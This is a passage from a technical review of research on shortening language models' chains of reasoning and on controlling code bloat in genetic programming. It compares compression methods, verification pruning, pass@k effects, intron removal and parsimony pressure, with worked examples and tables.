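The method lowered accuracy more on harder problems. On Dolci, a set of maths problems where the original model's correct traces averaged 6,915 tokens, training on questions from the same set lowered accuracy at the full limit from 34.2% to 24.2%. One reason may be that the random cut often comes before the decisive step. The student is then trained to give an answer it cannot yet work out, which encourages guessing.

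### Continuing from a summary

The methods above train a model to write less. *Accordion-Thinking* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead lets it reason at length, but periodically replaces the detailed reasoning with a summary of what the model has found. The model then continues from only the question and the summaries so far, so the summaries have to contain every earlier result that the rest of the solution needs.

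To teach the format, Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite long traces as two to six segments, each followed by a summary of at least 100 tokens. With a looser instruction, models learned to write summaries such as "I calculated the result", which are useless once the calculation is gone.

After fine-tuning on the rewritten traces, the models still scored lower with only their summaries than with the details available. Averaged over five maths benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 48.5% with the details and 45.7% with only the summaries. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the gap was 4.9 points.

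Reinforcement learning closed the gap. Yang and colleagues discarded the details during training as well, so a model that left a necessary number out of a summary tended to fail and earn no reward. The larger model then scored 52.7% from summaries alone, compared with 52.2% for a version given ordinary reinforcement learning, which kept all its details visible in training and when answering. That version had not learned to write adequate summaries, and its score fell to 50.3% when it had to work from them.

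The method saves memory but does not reduce the total amount of reasoning. The longest stretch of text the larger model had to keep available on AIME 2024 fell from 10,300 tokens to 4,400, and on a GPU with limited memory the smaller model generated three to four times as many tokens per second. During training, the total amount of reasoning was slightly higher, at about 5,500 tokens per problem compared with 5,000.

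## When shortened reasoning costs accuracy

In every comparison that Griot and colleagues made, students trained on full traces were more accurate than students trained on compressed ones. Other experiments have found that compressed traces produce more accurate students, sometimes by ten points. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers removed and in how much the students had learned from the full traces. The conclusion also depends on how one defines preserved capability.

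### Three meanings of preserved capability

In the narrowest sense, a student trained on shortened traces has kept its capability if it is as accurate as one trained on full traces on new problems of the kind both trained on. A stronger claim is that it is also as accurate on harder or unfamiliar problems. A third claim is that it solves as many problems when both students get several attempts at each.

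An average can support the first claim and hide the failure of the second. Suppose a test has 90 easy problems and 10 hard ones:

| Training traces | Easy problems right | Hard problems right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| full | 81 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 87% |
| shortened | 84 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 86% |

The overall score falls by one point, although the student has lost two thirds of the hard problems it could have solved.

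*PACE* (2026) reports results on MATH-500, which sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty. A model compressed with no control over how much it cut scored 96% at level 1 and 7% at level 5. With controls that adapt to difficulty, the model scored 79% at level 4, against 77% for the original, and used 58% fewer tokens. *ConPress* (2026) also found accuracy largely stable at every level with a method that shortened reasoning less on harder problems.

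A model can answer familiar problems correctly even when its reasoning is useless. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a model trained on school maths problems with reasoning traces swapped between problems still answered 82% of familiar problems correctly, although every trace it wrote belonged to some other problem. But models trained on proper traces did far better on problems that needed more steps than the training problems.

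Compressing a model's reasoning can cause losses that accuracy scores don't measure. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) found that one compression method lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a safety benchmark by about 10 points.

### Deleting symbols and rearranging steps

The broadest comparison of conditions is *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, by Lyu, Chen and colleagues. Their main student model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned either on 5,000 short traces or on a smaller set of long ones called LIMO. They shortened the traces in different ways and tested the students on maths and "general" questions from science and academic exams.

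One set of experiments deleted either single words or whole steps. LLMLingua-2, the scoring model that TokenSkip uses, chose what to delete in some runs. In others, the choice depended on entropy or surprise, and the words or steps that a language model found hardest to predict went first. With full short traces, the student scored 67.1% on maths. With shortened ones, it scored as follows:

| Score used | Words, 70% kept | Words, 50% kept | Steps, 70% kept | Steps, 50% kept |
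|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMLingua-2 | 59.4% | 49.0% | 61.7% | 50.1% |
| entropy | 46.3% | 31.2% | 58.3% | 46.5% |
| surprise | 42.2% | 33.3% | 58.5% | 45.0% |

(The paper's main table seems to have the labels for words and steps the wrong way round, because its follow-up experiments repeat the same figures under the opposite labels.)

The choice of score made little difference when deleting whole steps but a large one when deleting single words, apparently because some scores delete more mathematical symbols than others. When the target was to delete 30% of the words, entropy and surprise removed 30% of the numbers, operators and logical terms. LLMLingua-2 removed only 15% of these, but more than half of the common function words. When Lyu and colleagues barred the surprise score from deleting symbols, accuracy rose from 42.2% to 63.2% at the 70% setting and from 33.3% to 60.8% at the 50%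 setting. Protecting the symbols may also have left more text, which would explain part of the gain.

Pruning reasoning traces can cause errors in a student model trained on them. Asked to solve −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8, a student trained on traces pruned using a measure of surprise wrote 2(x1) instead of 2(x − 1) and concluded that x lies between −1 and 8, when the correct upper limit is 5.

Shortening the traces reduced accuracy less on general questions. The student scored 35.4% with full traces, between 34% and 38% with half of the words removed, and between 30% and 33% with half of the steps removed. Lyu and colleagues suggest that general questions allow many valid lines of reasoning, whereas a maths solution depends on exact intermediate values. Memory may also help, since the general questions are multiple-choice.

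In a second set of experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote the traces, with instructions that changed their structure to different degrees. The table gives the results for short traces with a target of half the original length:

| Rewriting | Llama 8B, maths | Llama 8B, general | Qwen 1.5B, maths | Qwen 1.5B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 67.1% | 35.4% | 53.1% | 33.6% |
| trim words, keep every step | 68.1% | 38.2% | 49.8% | 41.0% |
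| delete, merge and rephrase steps | 58.8% | 40.6% | 48.8% | 48.7% |
| keep only the key information | 58.0% | 22.9% | 49.3% | 43.3% |
| start again from a template | 49.4% | 43.4% | 27.5% | 46.4% |

The rewriter didn't keep to the target length. Trimmed traces kept 76% of their length, while the next two kinds of rewriting kept about 60%, so the comparison favours trimming. But trimming still had an advantage for Llama at similar lengths. With about 75% to 78% of the text left, the student scored 68.1% on maths after trimming, 61.5% after step editing and 60.7% with only the key information.

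Lyu and colleagues conclude that maths accuracy falls steadily as the rewriting departs further from the original structure. This holds for Llama, but the small Qwen model's accuracy differs by no more than a point across the first three kinds of rewriting and drops sharply only with the template. They also argue that heavy rewriting can remove noise from general reasoning, which fits most of the table but not Llama's drop to 22.9%.

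In one of the template failures, the problem was to add f(−2), f(−1) and f(0) for f(x) = (3x − 2)/(x − 2). The student noticed that f is undefined at x = 2, then declared the three values undefined too without substituting into the formula. The student trained on trimmed traces worked out 2 + 5/3 + 1 = 14/3.

Deleting half of the steps from long traces seemed to have almost no effect on maths accuracy, which was 27.1% with full traces and between 25.9% and 27.2% with half of the steps gone. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the repetition in long traces. However, accuracy was lower, at 22.0% to 24.6%, when 70% of the steps remained, so differences of a few points are probably noise. The student may also have learned little from the small set of full traces, in which case deleting steps could not have lowered accuracy much.

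Shortening the long traces used for training did not reliably shorten the student models' answers. After training on traces with half of the steps removed, the students wrote 60% to 72% as much as before on maths. When the traces were instead rewritten to a target of half their length, three of the four kinds of rewriting led the students to write 13% to 31% more than before.

These experiments mainly measure accuracy on ordinary benchmark problems, with one attempt each. The students trained on LIMO's maths problems also answered general questions, which tested them on unfamiliar material, but the averages don't separate easy problems from hard ones.

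### Removing verification

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pruning Improve Reasoning?*, asked which kinds of reasoning step a student model can do without. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro separate the steps in each training trace from connecting phrases such as "Now I need to check", then link each step to the earlier ones it depends on, forming a graph of the argument. They scored each step by how much removing it raised the perplexity of the text up to the end of the next step, and deleted either the lowest-scoring steps or every step of a given kind.

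They fine-tuned two reasoning models on the pruned traces and averaged the accuracy over five benchmarks:

| Removed from the training traces | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 57.7% | 57.0% |
| all verification steps | 62.9% | 63.0% |
| all steps of the derivation | 38.1% | 41.5% |
| both | 10.4% | 18.1% |
| connecting phrases within the verification | 31.8% | 30.4% |

Zhao and colleagues found that removing the steps that derive a result lowered accuracy, but removing all the verification steps raised both models' scores on all five benchmarks. The size of the gain is uncertain, because more than half of Llama's gain came from AMC 2023, a competition with only 40 problems. When they removed only some of the verification steps, Llama's average was slightly below the original, and its AMC score ranged from 37.5% to 60%, compared with 80% after removing them all.

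The result for connecting phrases is hard to believe. Each model solved only one of the 40 AMC problems, but 28% of the harder AIME problems and about 80% of MATH-500. If the models had stopped giving answers in the expected format on some tests, that would explain the pattern better than a loss of ability.

In one example from the paper, the task is to find the ratio of a room's length to its perimeter, given a length of 19 feet and a width of 11 feet. The original 503-token trace calculates the perimeter as 60 feet, gives the ratio as 19:60, checks whether it can be simplified and then repeats the calculation. The pruned trace stops at 19:60, after 181 tokens. Removing the check doesn't affect the answer here, but for a room of 20 by 10 feet the check would change the answer from 20:60 to 1:3. A deletion that makes no difference in training may matter elsewhere, as with the simplified Push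 programs, which usually did better on unseen cases but occasionally broke.

The student models may still have checked their work after this training. They had learned to write long traces beforehand, and afterwards they wrote only 6% and 10% fewer tokens. The experiment therefore shows that this training text didn't need verification steps, but not that the models could reason without them.

Lyu and colleagues found no special benefit in deleting reflective steps, which they identified by words such as "wait" and "hmm". About 30% of the steps in their long traces were reflective. When they varied how many of a fixed number of deleted steps were reflective, maths accuracy changed by at most 1.6 points. A keyword search is a cruder way to find verification than reading the whole argument, so the two results don't strictly conflict.

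Zhao and colleagues also scored only single attempts. They count two of their benchmarks as unfamiliar material, but one of these, GSM8K, is fairly easy. On the other, a varied collection of reasoning puzzles, removing verification raised Llama's score by one point.

### When full traces teach little

In *Concise Reasoning, Big Gains*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025) adapt the length of each trace to its problem. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, rates each problem as simple, moderately complex or highly complex, then rewrites the long trace in a matching template. The template for simple problems has an analysis, an approach and a summary. The one for moderately complex problems adds a reflection on the first approach and an improvement, and the one for highly complex problems divides the task into sub-problems. Rewritten traces average 720 tokens, compared with about 6,800 in the original collection.

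On the same 25,000 problems, short traces gave all six students a higher average than long ones, by 4 to 11 points over eleven benchmarks. Long traces gave better results in only 4 of the 66 individual comparisons. One was on graduate-level science questions, where a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 32.3% with long traces and 29.8% with short ones.

However, the long traces were a weak baseline. Before training, that model averaged 53% on the ten benchmarks for which Wu and colleagues also report its original score. Training on short traces raised the average to 56%, and training on long traces lowered it to 52%. On AIME 2024, the model solved four of the 30 problems before training, seven after training on short traces and one after training on long ones.

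One possible cause is that the published training settings limit each sequence to 8,192 tokens. The traces averaged 6,800 tokens, so many of the long ones would not have fitted, and a student trained on traces that break off may learn to reason without reaching an answer. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) found such an effect in models that operate websites. The models completed 41.5% of tasks after training on full reasoning and 33.6% after training on none, but 31.0% or 26.8% when the reasoning broke off in the middle.

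The rewriting template is essentially the one that gave Lyu and colleagues their worst maths results. The outcomes may differ because Lyu and colleagues started with short traces that left little to cut. Students trained on the full versions wrote only about 530 tokens on maths. A trace of 6,800 tokens can shrink to 720 and still keep every calculation. Wu and colleagues didn't compare their method with the same rewriting at one fixed length, so it isn't clear how much the adjustment for difficulty contributes.

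The best trace length may also depend on the size of the student model. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter student scored over 10 points lower on two maths benchmarks when trained on long traces than on short ones, while a 32-billion-parameter student gained about 15 points on average from the long ones. *CoT-Valve* (2025) found that a 1-billion-parameter student learned best from moderately short traces, but larger models did not. According to *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026), long traces that keep changing direction without following an idea through teach students to get stuck in the same way.

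*Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites earlier findings that small students learn better from short solutions. But full traces were better even for Griot and colleagues' 0.8-billion-parameter student. Their training set was large and allowed 16,384 tokens per sequence, so a small student may be able to learn from long traces if it sees enough of them in full.

Wu and colleagues report several difficult benchmarks separately, so their results do say something about harder problems. They too scored single attempts.

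### Why some steps resist merging

*Chain Of Thought Compression* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses mathematically why a model may fail to learn to skip steps. It uses the parity problem, in which the model receives a row of random values, each +1 or −1, and must learn to multiply certain of them without being told which.

With written steps, the model multiplies the values in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on, so each step depends on only two earlier values. If the training text leaves out the first round of products, the model has to learn how a result depends on four values at once. Knowing three of the four gives no information about their product, so the model can't approach the right rule by learning part of it first.

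Let r be the number of values that jointly determine a step's result and m the number of tokens in the context. The main result is that the training signal for such a step shrinks in proportion to m^(−r), and the number of examples needed grows roughly as m^(2(r−1)). For m = 20, a step that combines two values needs about 20² = 400 examples and one that combines four needs about 20⁶ = 64 million, up to a constant factor. The number of examples needed therefore depends on compression granularity, the number of elementary operations merged into one written step. Merging three multiplications into one step raises r from 2 to 4.

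Removing steps doesn't make every chain this hard. A model can learn to go directly from the Louvre to Europe, because each fact leads to the next and the shortcut still depends on a single starting point. Li and colleagues call such problems reducible and parity irreducible. They argue that common-sense questions are mostly reducible and maths problems are more often irreducible, which agrees with Lyu and colleagues' experiments, where maths was more fragile.

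The proof assumes a simplified language model with a single attention layer and another layer designed for parity. It also replaces the written steps with internal vectors, whereas the methods above produce shorter text. The exponents therefore can't predict how many shortened traces a large pretrained model needs. Most maths problems are also less extreme than parity, where partial knowledge doesn't help.

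In an experiment on logic puzzles, Qwen3-4B solved 100% of them with written reasoning steps and 77.9% when learned vectors replaced the steps. Accuracy was 95.0% when training also pushed each vector to resemble the model's internal representation of the step it replaced. The test puzzles took 3 to 10 steps, like those in training, so the results measure accuracy only on puzzles of familiar length.

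### Several attempts at the same problem

A student with the same accuracy on single attempts may still have lost some of its ability to find different solutions. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, estimate it by sampling n attempts at each problem, counting the c correct ones and averaging this quantity over all problems:

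1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If 2 of 10 attempts are right, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@3 is 1 − 56/120 ≈ 0.53.

Pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in half of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 50%, and its pass@8, the chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts, is 99.6%. After training, it always solves the first problem but solves the second in only a tenth of its attempts. Pass@1 rises to 55%, but pass@8 falls to 78%.

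Nguyen and colleagues produced this effect by fine-tuning small models on chains of simple equations. Each solution began with a choice between two chains, only one of which led to the variable in question, and the training text gave no reason for the choice. During training, pass@1 kept rising, while pass@k for larger k rose at first and then fell. The models had become confident in their first choice whether or not it was right. When the solutions worked backwards from the target, which removed the choice, pass@k stayed close to perfect. Adding a short reason for each choice to the forward solutions also prevented the decline.

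The result from Nguyen and colleagues suggests a risk in compressing traces, although they did not test compression. A long trace may contain a failed attempt, an explanation of why it failed, and then a different approach that works. If a compressor deletes the failed attempt, the student learns from the successful approach without the reason for choosing it.

The lost solutions may be recoverable. When Nguyen and colleagues made a fine-tuned model start its GSM8K attempts with different words, much of the decline in pass@k disappeared. Compression also doesn't always cause such a decline. *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) sampled 256 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem before and after compressing a model's reasoning, and found almost identical pass@k at every k from 1 to 128.

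## Simplifying programs during evolution, and why they grow again

When a simplified program goes back into the population, crossover and mutation add code to its descendants, just as they did to its ancestors. Online simplification therefore has to work against whatever made the programs grow. Since the mid-1990s, researchers have removed introns to test whether they cause bloat, and the programs have usually kept growing.

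### Growth moves to other code

In *Code Growth in Genetic Programming*, Soule, Foster and Dickinson (1996) studied programs that guide an agent through a maze. Without any control, the programs grew indefinitely, whether or not the growth improved them. Most of the added code was non-functional. When Soule and colleagues removed the non-functional code, the programs still grew, mainly by adding functional code that never ran.

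A small invented program for such an agent contains both kinds of useless code:

```
if wall ahead:
    turn left
else:
    do nothing
    if wall ahead:
        step back, turn right
    else:
        step forward
```

The "do nothing" instruction runs whenever the way is clear and has no effect. "Step back, turn right" would move the agent, but it never runs, because the program reaches the second test only when there is no wall ahead. A clean-up that removes instructions without any function deletes "do nothing" but keeps "step back, turn right".

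The remaining code can benefit a program in all the ways the removed code did. A crossover cut inside a branch that never runs is harmless, and the subtree inserted there can be any size, so protection and removal bias both still operate. Each clean-up strips out "do nothing" instructions, but a family of programs padded with moves that never run keeps its padding and passes it on. This explanation is an inference from the two theories, but it would account for the shift that Soule and colleagues observed.

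Of the two controls tried, clean-up and a penalty on longer programs, only the penalty appeared to bound program size. This is probably because the penalty counts every node, whatever it does, while clean-up removes only the redundant code it can detect.

A better clean-up would detect more padding. Jackson's visit marking, for instance, would find the branch that never runs, but even combined with algebraic rules it misses some padding. Code that strongly affects fitness can also grow, though slowly, and exact simplification has to preserve what that code does.

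Smith and Harries (1998) likewise found that removing introns slowed growth but did not stop it. The slower growth is weak evidence that introns drive bloat, because removing introns deletes nodes, so the average size would be lower even if something else were adding them. The continued growth is more informative, because it means the removed introns cannot have been the only cause.

### Whether introns cause the growth

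The two causes of growth that Soule and Foster suspected, protection and removal bias, normally act together. To separate them, they used non-destructive crossover, which discards a child that is worse than its parent and keeps the parent instead. Padding is then much less useful as protection, because the parent keeps its place in the population even after a harmful cut. They tested two forms of this crossover and concluded that protection and removal bias are distinct causes of growth, both present in at least two problems.

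Soule reached a similar conclusion in a doctoral dissertation, using three test problems from very different fields. Protection definitely caused growth but could not explain all of it. Removal bias also occurred, and produced enough growth to account for the rest.

A full tree of 31 nodes, in which every operation has two arguments, illustrates how removal bias works. It contains 16 subtrees of one node, 8 of three nodes, 4 of seven, 2 of fifteen, and the whole tree. A cut at a random node removes 4.2 nodes on average. If the other parent has the same shape, the inserted subtree also averages 4.2 nodes, so the average child still has 31 nodes.

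Suppose a child survives only if the cut fell in the bottom two levels, where it does the least damage. Those cuts remove 1.7 nodes on average, but the inserted subtrees still average 4.2, so the surviving children average 33.5 nodes, 8% more than their parents.

The same arithmetic may explain why sparse trees grew faster than dense ones in Soule's experiments. In a 31-node tree where every operation has at least one single leaf as an argument, the average subtree has 8.7 nodes. Crossover between such trees inserts pieces about twice as large as crossover between dense trees does, while a cut near the tips still removes very little.

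*Code Growth is Not Caused by Introns* (Luke, 2000) tested the role of introns more directly by stopping inviable code from spreading through the population. Inviable code is a kind of intron that cannot affect the program's result even if it is replaced with other code, such as the expression in brackets in 0·(…). Other researchers had blamed inviable code in particular for growth, but the trees grew more when it was stopped from spreading.

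Luke argues that inviable code becomes more common because trees grow, so introns are a result of growth. This is plausible, since a larger tree has more places where a multiplication by zero or a condition that is always true can stop code beneath it from affecting the output. It also explains how introns and program size can rise together in run after run even if introns don't cause the growth, as the protection hypothesis assumes they do.

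Luke (2003), in *Modification Point Depth and Genome Growth in Genetic Programming*, proposes that growth depends on how deep in the tree crossover or mutation makes its change. A change far from the root is less likely to harm the child's chances of survival. Depth in turn goes with two things that determine the size of the child:

- Deep points are more common in large trees. A random node lies 3.2 levels below the root on average in a full tree of 31 nodes, and 5.1 levels below it in a full tree of 127. The children that survive therefore tend to have large parents.
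- Deep points have small subtrees beneath them, so the children that survive tend to have lost little code, as in the calculation above.

Even without introns, when a change to any part of a tree can affect the output, changes lower in the tree do so less often, and that is enough to favour large trees. Suppose each operation on the way to the root passes a change on four times out of five. A change three levels down then reaches the output about half the time, and a change five levels down about a third of the time.

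Luke's model resembles removal bias, because in both the surviving children have lost less code than they gained. Soule and Foster explain the harmless cuts by introns low in the tree, whereas in Luke's model depth alone is enough to explain them. A population without introns should therefore still bloat, which fits the continued growth that Soule and colleagues, and Smith and Harries, saw after removing introns.

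The reason blocking inviable code makes trees grow faster is less obvious. It may leave fewer harmless places for crossover to cut, which would make deep cuts a greater advantage, and large trees have more places for deep cuts.

Luke thinks this evidence directly contradicts intron theories, at least for programs stored as trees. That may go too far, since Soule and Heckendorn's tests with single-node mutations still support protection as one of several causes of growth. But if depth alone also causes growth, even removing every intron would not stop it.

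### What stripped programs lose

Removing introns can also make the search worse. Haynes (1996), in *Duplication of Coding Segments in Genetic Programming*, removed the non-coding parts of programs and returned the stripped programs to the population. The population then converged prematurely: its programs became alike before the search had found a good enough one. Haynes's explanation is that the non-coding parts had served as a protective backup.

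Suppose 20 of a program's 100 nodes are useful. About a fifth of random cuts fall in useful code, but once the other 80 nodes are stripped out, every cut does. Most children are then worse than their parents, and selection discards them. The survivors are mainly copies of a few good programs, so the population loses variety.

Redundant code may also be useful because, as Wong and Zhang point out, it gives evolution a more diverse selection of fragments to work with. Simplifying the programs removes those fragments from the population.

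Haynes then duplicated the coding segments of the stripped programs before putting them back. A cut that breaks one copy leaves the other intact. With this change, learning was significantly faster on the problem Haynes studied, and Haynes also applied the method to other domains.

Duplication works only if the second copy is harmless. A program that produces a list of items can usually name an item twice without affecting the result, but adding a formula to itself doubles the result. When the second copy is harmless, exact simplification could delete one of the copies without changing the output. Haynes in effect replaced one kind of redundancy with another, which restored some of the length that stripping had removed. The new redundancy is probably more valuable, because crossover can take working pieces from it.

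### Destroying and creating building blocks

Wong and Zhang also expected online simplification to do harm, because it might destroy building blocks, the small pieces of useful code that crossover combines into better programs. To test this, they evolved populations of 500 programs for up to 50 generations and varied how often they applied their algebraic rules. Their four tasks included fitting a complicated function defined in several pieces and telling apart the two sides of two New Zealand coins in photographs.

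| Simplification | Function: nodes | Function: seconds | Function: error | Coins: nodes | Coins: seconds | Coins: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 104.4 | 5.14 | 83.8 | 44.5 | 1.66 | 97.3% |
| every generation | 74.4 | 5.21 | 92.9 | 32.5 | 1.70 | 96.4% |
| every 2 generations | 74.8 | 4.27 | 67.3 | 34.7 | 1.49 | 97.4% |
| every 4 generations | 77.3 | 4.15 | 82.5 | 34.9 | 1.48 | 97.4% |
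| every 6 generations | 75.5 | 3.99 | 85.3 | 36.6 | 1.52 | 95.4% |

Simplifying in every generation saved no time, because applying the rules took about as much time as the smaller programs saved. Simplifying less often shortened the runs by 17% to 22% on the function and 8% to 11% on the coins. It also kept the programs almost as small, which suggests that the removed code takes more than a few generations to grow back in full.

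Wong and Zhang conclude that simplification improved fitness as well as speed and size, and suggest simplifying every second generation as a starting point. The evidence for better fitness is thin. On the function, the standard deviation between runs was 59 to 94, about as large as the errors. Simplifying in every generation gave the worst result on the function but the best on the face recognition task. A safer conclusion is that simplification did no measurable harm.

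Wong and Zhang explain the lack of harm differently for early and late in a run. Early on, crossover can preserve good building blocks and assemble larger ones, which offsets the loss of those that simplification destroys. Later, when programs are large and crossover is mostly disruptive, simplification supplies new material by reorganising the programs. They suggest treating simplification as another genetic operator, alongside crossover and mutation.

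Simplification preserves a program's output but can still create something new, because it changes the pieces that crossover works on. In Wong and Zhang's system, random constants lie between −1 and 1. If a program contains 0.9 + 0.8, the rules replace the sum with 1.7, a value that no single node could have had at the start. Crossover can then move it as a unit. Reducing (x + 0)·y to x·y also leaves x and y in a piece of three nodes instead of five, which later cuts are less likely to break.

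Wong and Zhang later tracked the constants in evolving populations. According to a summary by Kinzett and colleagues, simplification destroyed or changed some constants and created others, and some of the new values became established in the population and contributed to the final solution.

Kinzett and colleagues looked for the same effect in larger pieces of code. They sorted all pieces three levels deep into 8,192 types by whether each node added or subtracted, multiplied or divided, read an input, or held a constant. For each run, they drew an image with one row per type and one column per generation. Darker points marked more common types, so a type that persisted appeared as an unbroken line.

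Without simplification, many lines continued through the whole run. With simplification, some broke off and new ones appeared. Kinzett and colleagues also sorted pieces two levels deep into finer types that distinguish addition from subtraction. These pieces behaved in much the same way. Turnover was greater for classifying wines than for classifying coins, which the researchers attribute to the wine task being harder.

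Kinzett and colleagues conclude that the new building blocks compensated for the lost ones, since the programs classified new examples about as accurately as before. But accuracy would also have held up if the lost blocks had never mattered. The images alone cannot settle this, because they show how common a type of code was, not whether it helped, and each comes from a single run that the researchers considered representative.

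The savings are better established. Kinzett and colleagues ran the system with and without simplification from the same initial populations. The median saving in computing time was 19% to 59% of the median time without simplification, depending on the task and settings. Memory use fell by 30% to 40% in most cases. On a task with photographs of faces, numerical simplification was significantly faster than algebraic simplification. Each photograph was described by 48 measurements, many of them probably redundant, and numerical simplification may have helped by dropping those that contributed little.

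These experiments don't refute Haynes, whose method removed the non-coding parts outright, while algebraic rules and local numerical tests leave much redundant code in place. Most of the experiments also ran for several generations between simplifications, so new padding could accumulate. In Wong and Zhang's tests, simplifying in every generation gave slightly worse fitness than no simplification on three of the four tasks, though the differences were well within the variation between runs.

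### When programs stop growing

Wong and Zhang limited their trees to six or eight levels, so their programs could not have grown indefinitely even without simplification. Kinzett and colleagues set no limit, because they wanted to know whether simplification alone could control bloat. They evolved populations of 1,000 programs and simplified them after the first generation and every fourth generation after that. The average program size dropped at each simplification and rose again until the next.

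Whether programs also grew over the whole run depended on how the system produced new ones. When 85% came from crossover and 10% from mutation, programs kept growing despite simplification, though more slowly than without it. When 15% came from crossover and 80% from mutation, their size levelled off.

Kinzett and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the inserted code. Their mutation operator inserts a random subtree of at most five levels, however large the program has become. Crossover inserts a piece of another evolved program, and these pieces get larger as the programs grow. In linear genetic programming, too, crossover adds a great deal to program size and mutation adds very little.

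Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose a clean-up every four generations removes 20% of each program. If programs gain 10 nodes per generation whatever their size, they settle into a cycle, growing from 160 nodes to 200 before the clean-up takes them back to 160. If they grow by 8% per generation, they grow by 36% between clean-ups, and removing 20% leaves them 9% larger than after the previous clean-up, so their size never settles.

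Even the stable cycle depends on the clean-up still removing 20% each time. The maze experiments suggest that it may remove less over time, as growth moves into code that the rules don't cover. Kinzett and colleagues followed their populations for 40 to 200 generations, so programs that had levelled off might still have grown in a much longer run.

The setting with little crossover also produced fewer errors on new examples in all three tasks. Smaller programs may be the reason, but shifting from crossover to mutation could have affected the search in other ways, and Kinzett and colleagues leave the question open.

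At every stage that Kinzett and colleagues examined, simplification had reduced the number of nodes in the middle levels of the trees but barely changed the number of levels. If Luke is right that growth depends on the depth of the changes, a simplified population keeps most of its tendency to grow. Thinning the trees may even increase that tendency, since Soule found that sparser trees grow faster.

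## Penalising length during the search

Simplifying programs during a run removes code that has already survived selection, and the programs then grow again. A size penalty changes selection itself, making a large program less likely to become a parent than a small one that works equally well. In Soule and colleagues' maze experiments, only such a penalty kept program size within bounds.

Genetic programmers call this parsimony pressure. The usual version subtracts an amount proportional to size:

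penalised fitness = fitness − c × size

The parsimony coefficient c is the fitness a program loses per node, where higher fitness is better. Most systems keep c constant throughout a run, which makes it hard to choose. If c is too small, the programs still bloat, and if it is too large, selection favours tiny programs that solve nothing. A value that works for one problem may fail on another.

### The price of a node

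Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, show how to calculate c instead of guessing it. Since crossover doesn't change the mean program size, provided it treats both parents alike, the expected mean size of the next generation is the mean size of the selected parents. If a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness, it follows that

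expected change in mean size = Cov(size, fitness) / mean fitness

Cov is the covariance, the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. It is positive here if larger programs tend to be fitter. The formula is a case of Price's theorem, which describes how selection changes the average of an inherited trait.

Suppose four programs have 2, 4, 6 and 8 nodes. The smallest is too small to solve anything and has a fitness of 0, while the other three have a fitness of 1. The mean size is 5, the mean fitness is 0.75 and the covariance is also 0.75, so the formula predicts that the mean size will grow by one node. This matches a direct calculation, since only the three larger programs can become parents and their mean size is 6. Those three are equally fit, so the population grows only because the smallest program fails.

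With the penalty, the covariance becomes Cov(size, fitness) − c × Var(size), where the variance, Var, is the average squared deviation from the mean size. It is zero when

c = Cov(size, fitness) / Var(size)

In the example, the variance is 5, so c is 0.75/5 = 0.15:

| Size | Fitness | Penalised fitness | Penalised fitness + 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
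| 8 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

The last column is needed because a program can't have a negative chance of becoming a parent. Adding the same constant to every fitness doesn't change the covariance. The parents' mean size is now (4 × 0.7 + 6 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.1)/1.2 = 5, so the programs no longer grow on average.

The ratio of covariance to variance is the slope of the straight line that best fits fitness against size. So c penalises each node by the average change in fitness that goes with one extra node in the current population. This slope changes during a run, so Poli and McPhee recalculate c in every generation. In runs of 500 generations on the 6-multiplexer, this kept the mean size close to its starting value. They could also make the mean size rise steadily, or rise and fall in a wave, by setting a different target size in each generation.

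The formula is exact only when selection is proportional to fitness. Tournament selection depends only on how the programs rank by fitness, so c becomes an approximation. More seriously, the covariance is the same whether larger programs are fitter because the problem needs more code or because tiny programs fail. Holding the size steady therefore blocks useful growth along with bloat.

*Overfitting detection and adaptive covariant parsimony pressure for symbolic regression* (2011) describes a way to relax the control on program size. The system compares the programs' fitness on training data and on separate validation data. If the two stop rising and falling together, which suggests that the programs have begun to fit chance patterns, it reduces the average program size. Otherwise it lets the programs grow. This reduced overfitting on two real data sets.

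### Populations that fail under the penalty

Parsimony pressure often lowers average performance. In *Effects of Code Growth and Parsimony Pressure*, Soule and Foster (1998) attribute this to "failed" populations, whose poor results obscure how well the other populations cope with the penalty. Suppose ten runs without a penalty all reach 85% accuracy, while with a penalty seven reach 95% and three collapse to 10%. The penalty lowers the average to 69.5%, although most of the penalised runs did better than any unpenalised run. Someone who can do several runs and keep only the best would be right to use the penalty.

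The four programs above show how a population can collapse. If c is 0.3 instead of 0.15, their penalised fitness is −0.6, −0.2, −0.8 and −1.4, so the useless program ranks above two of the three that work. If c is more than 0.5, it ranks first. The collapse may also reinforce itself, because once most of the population is tiny and useless, size has little relation to fitness and the penalty alone determines which programs become parents. This is an inference from the formula, but it fits another of Soule and Foster's findings, that the relationship between size and performance within a population partly indicates whether the population will succeed or fail.

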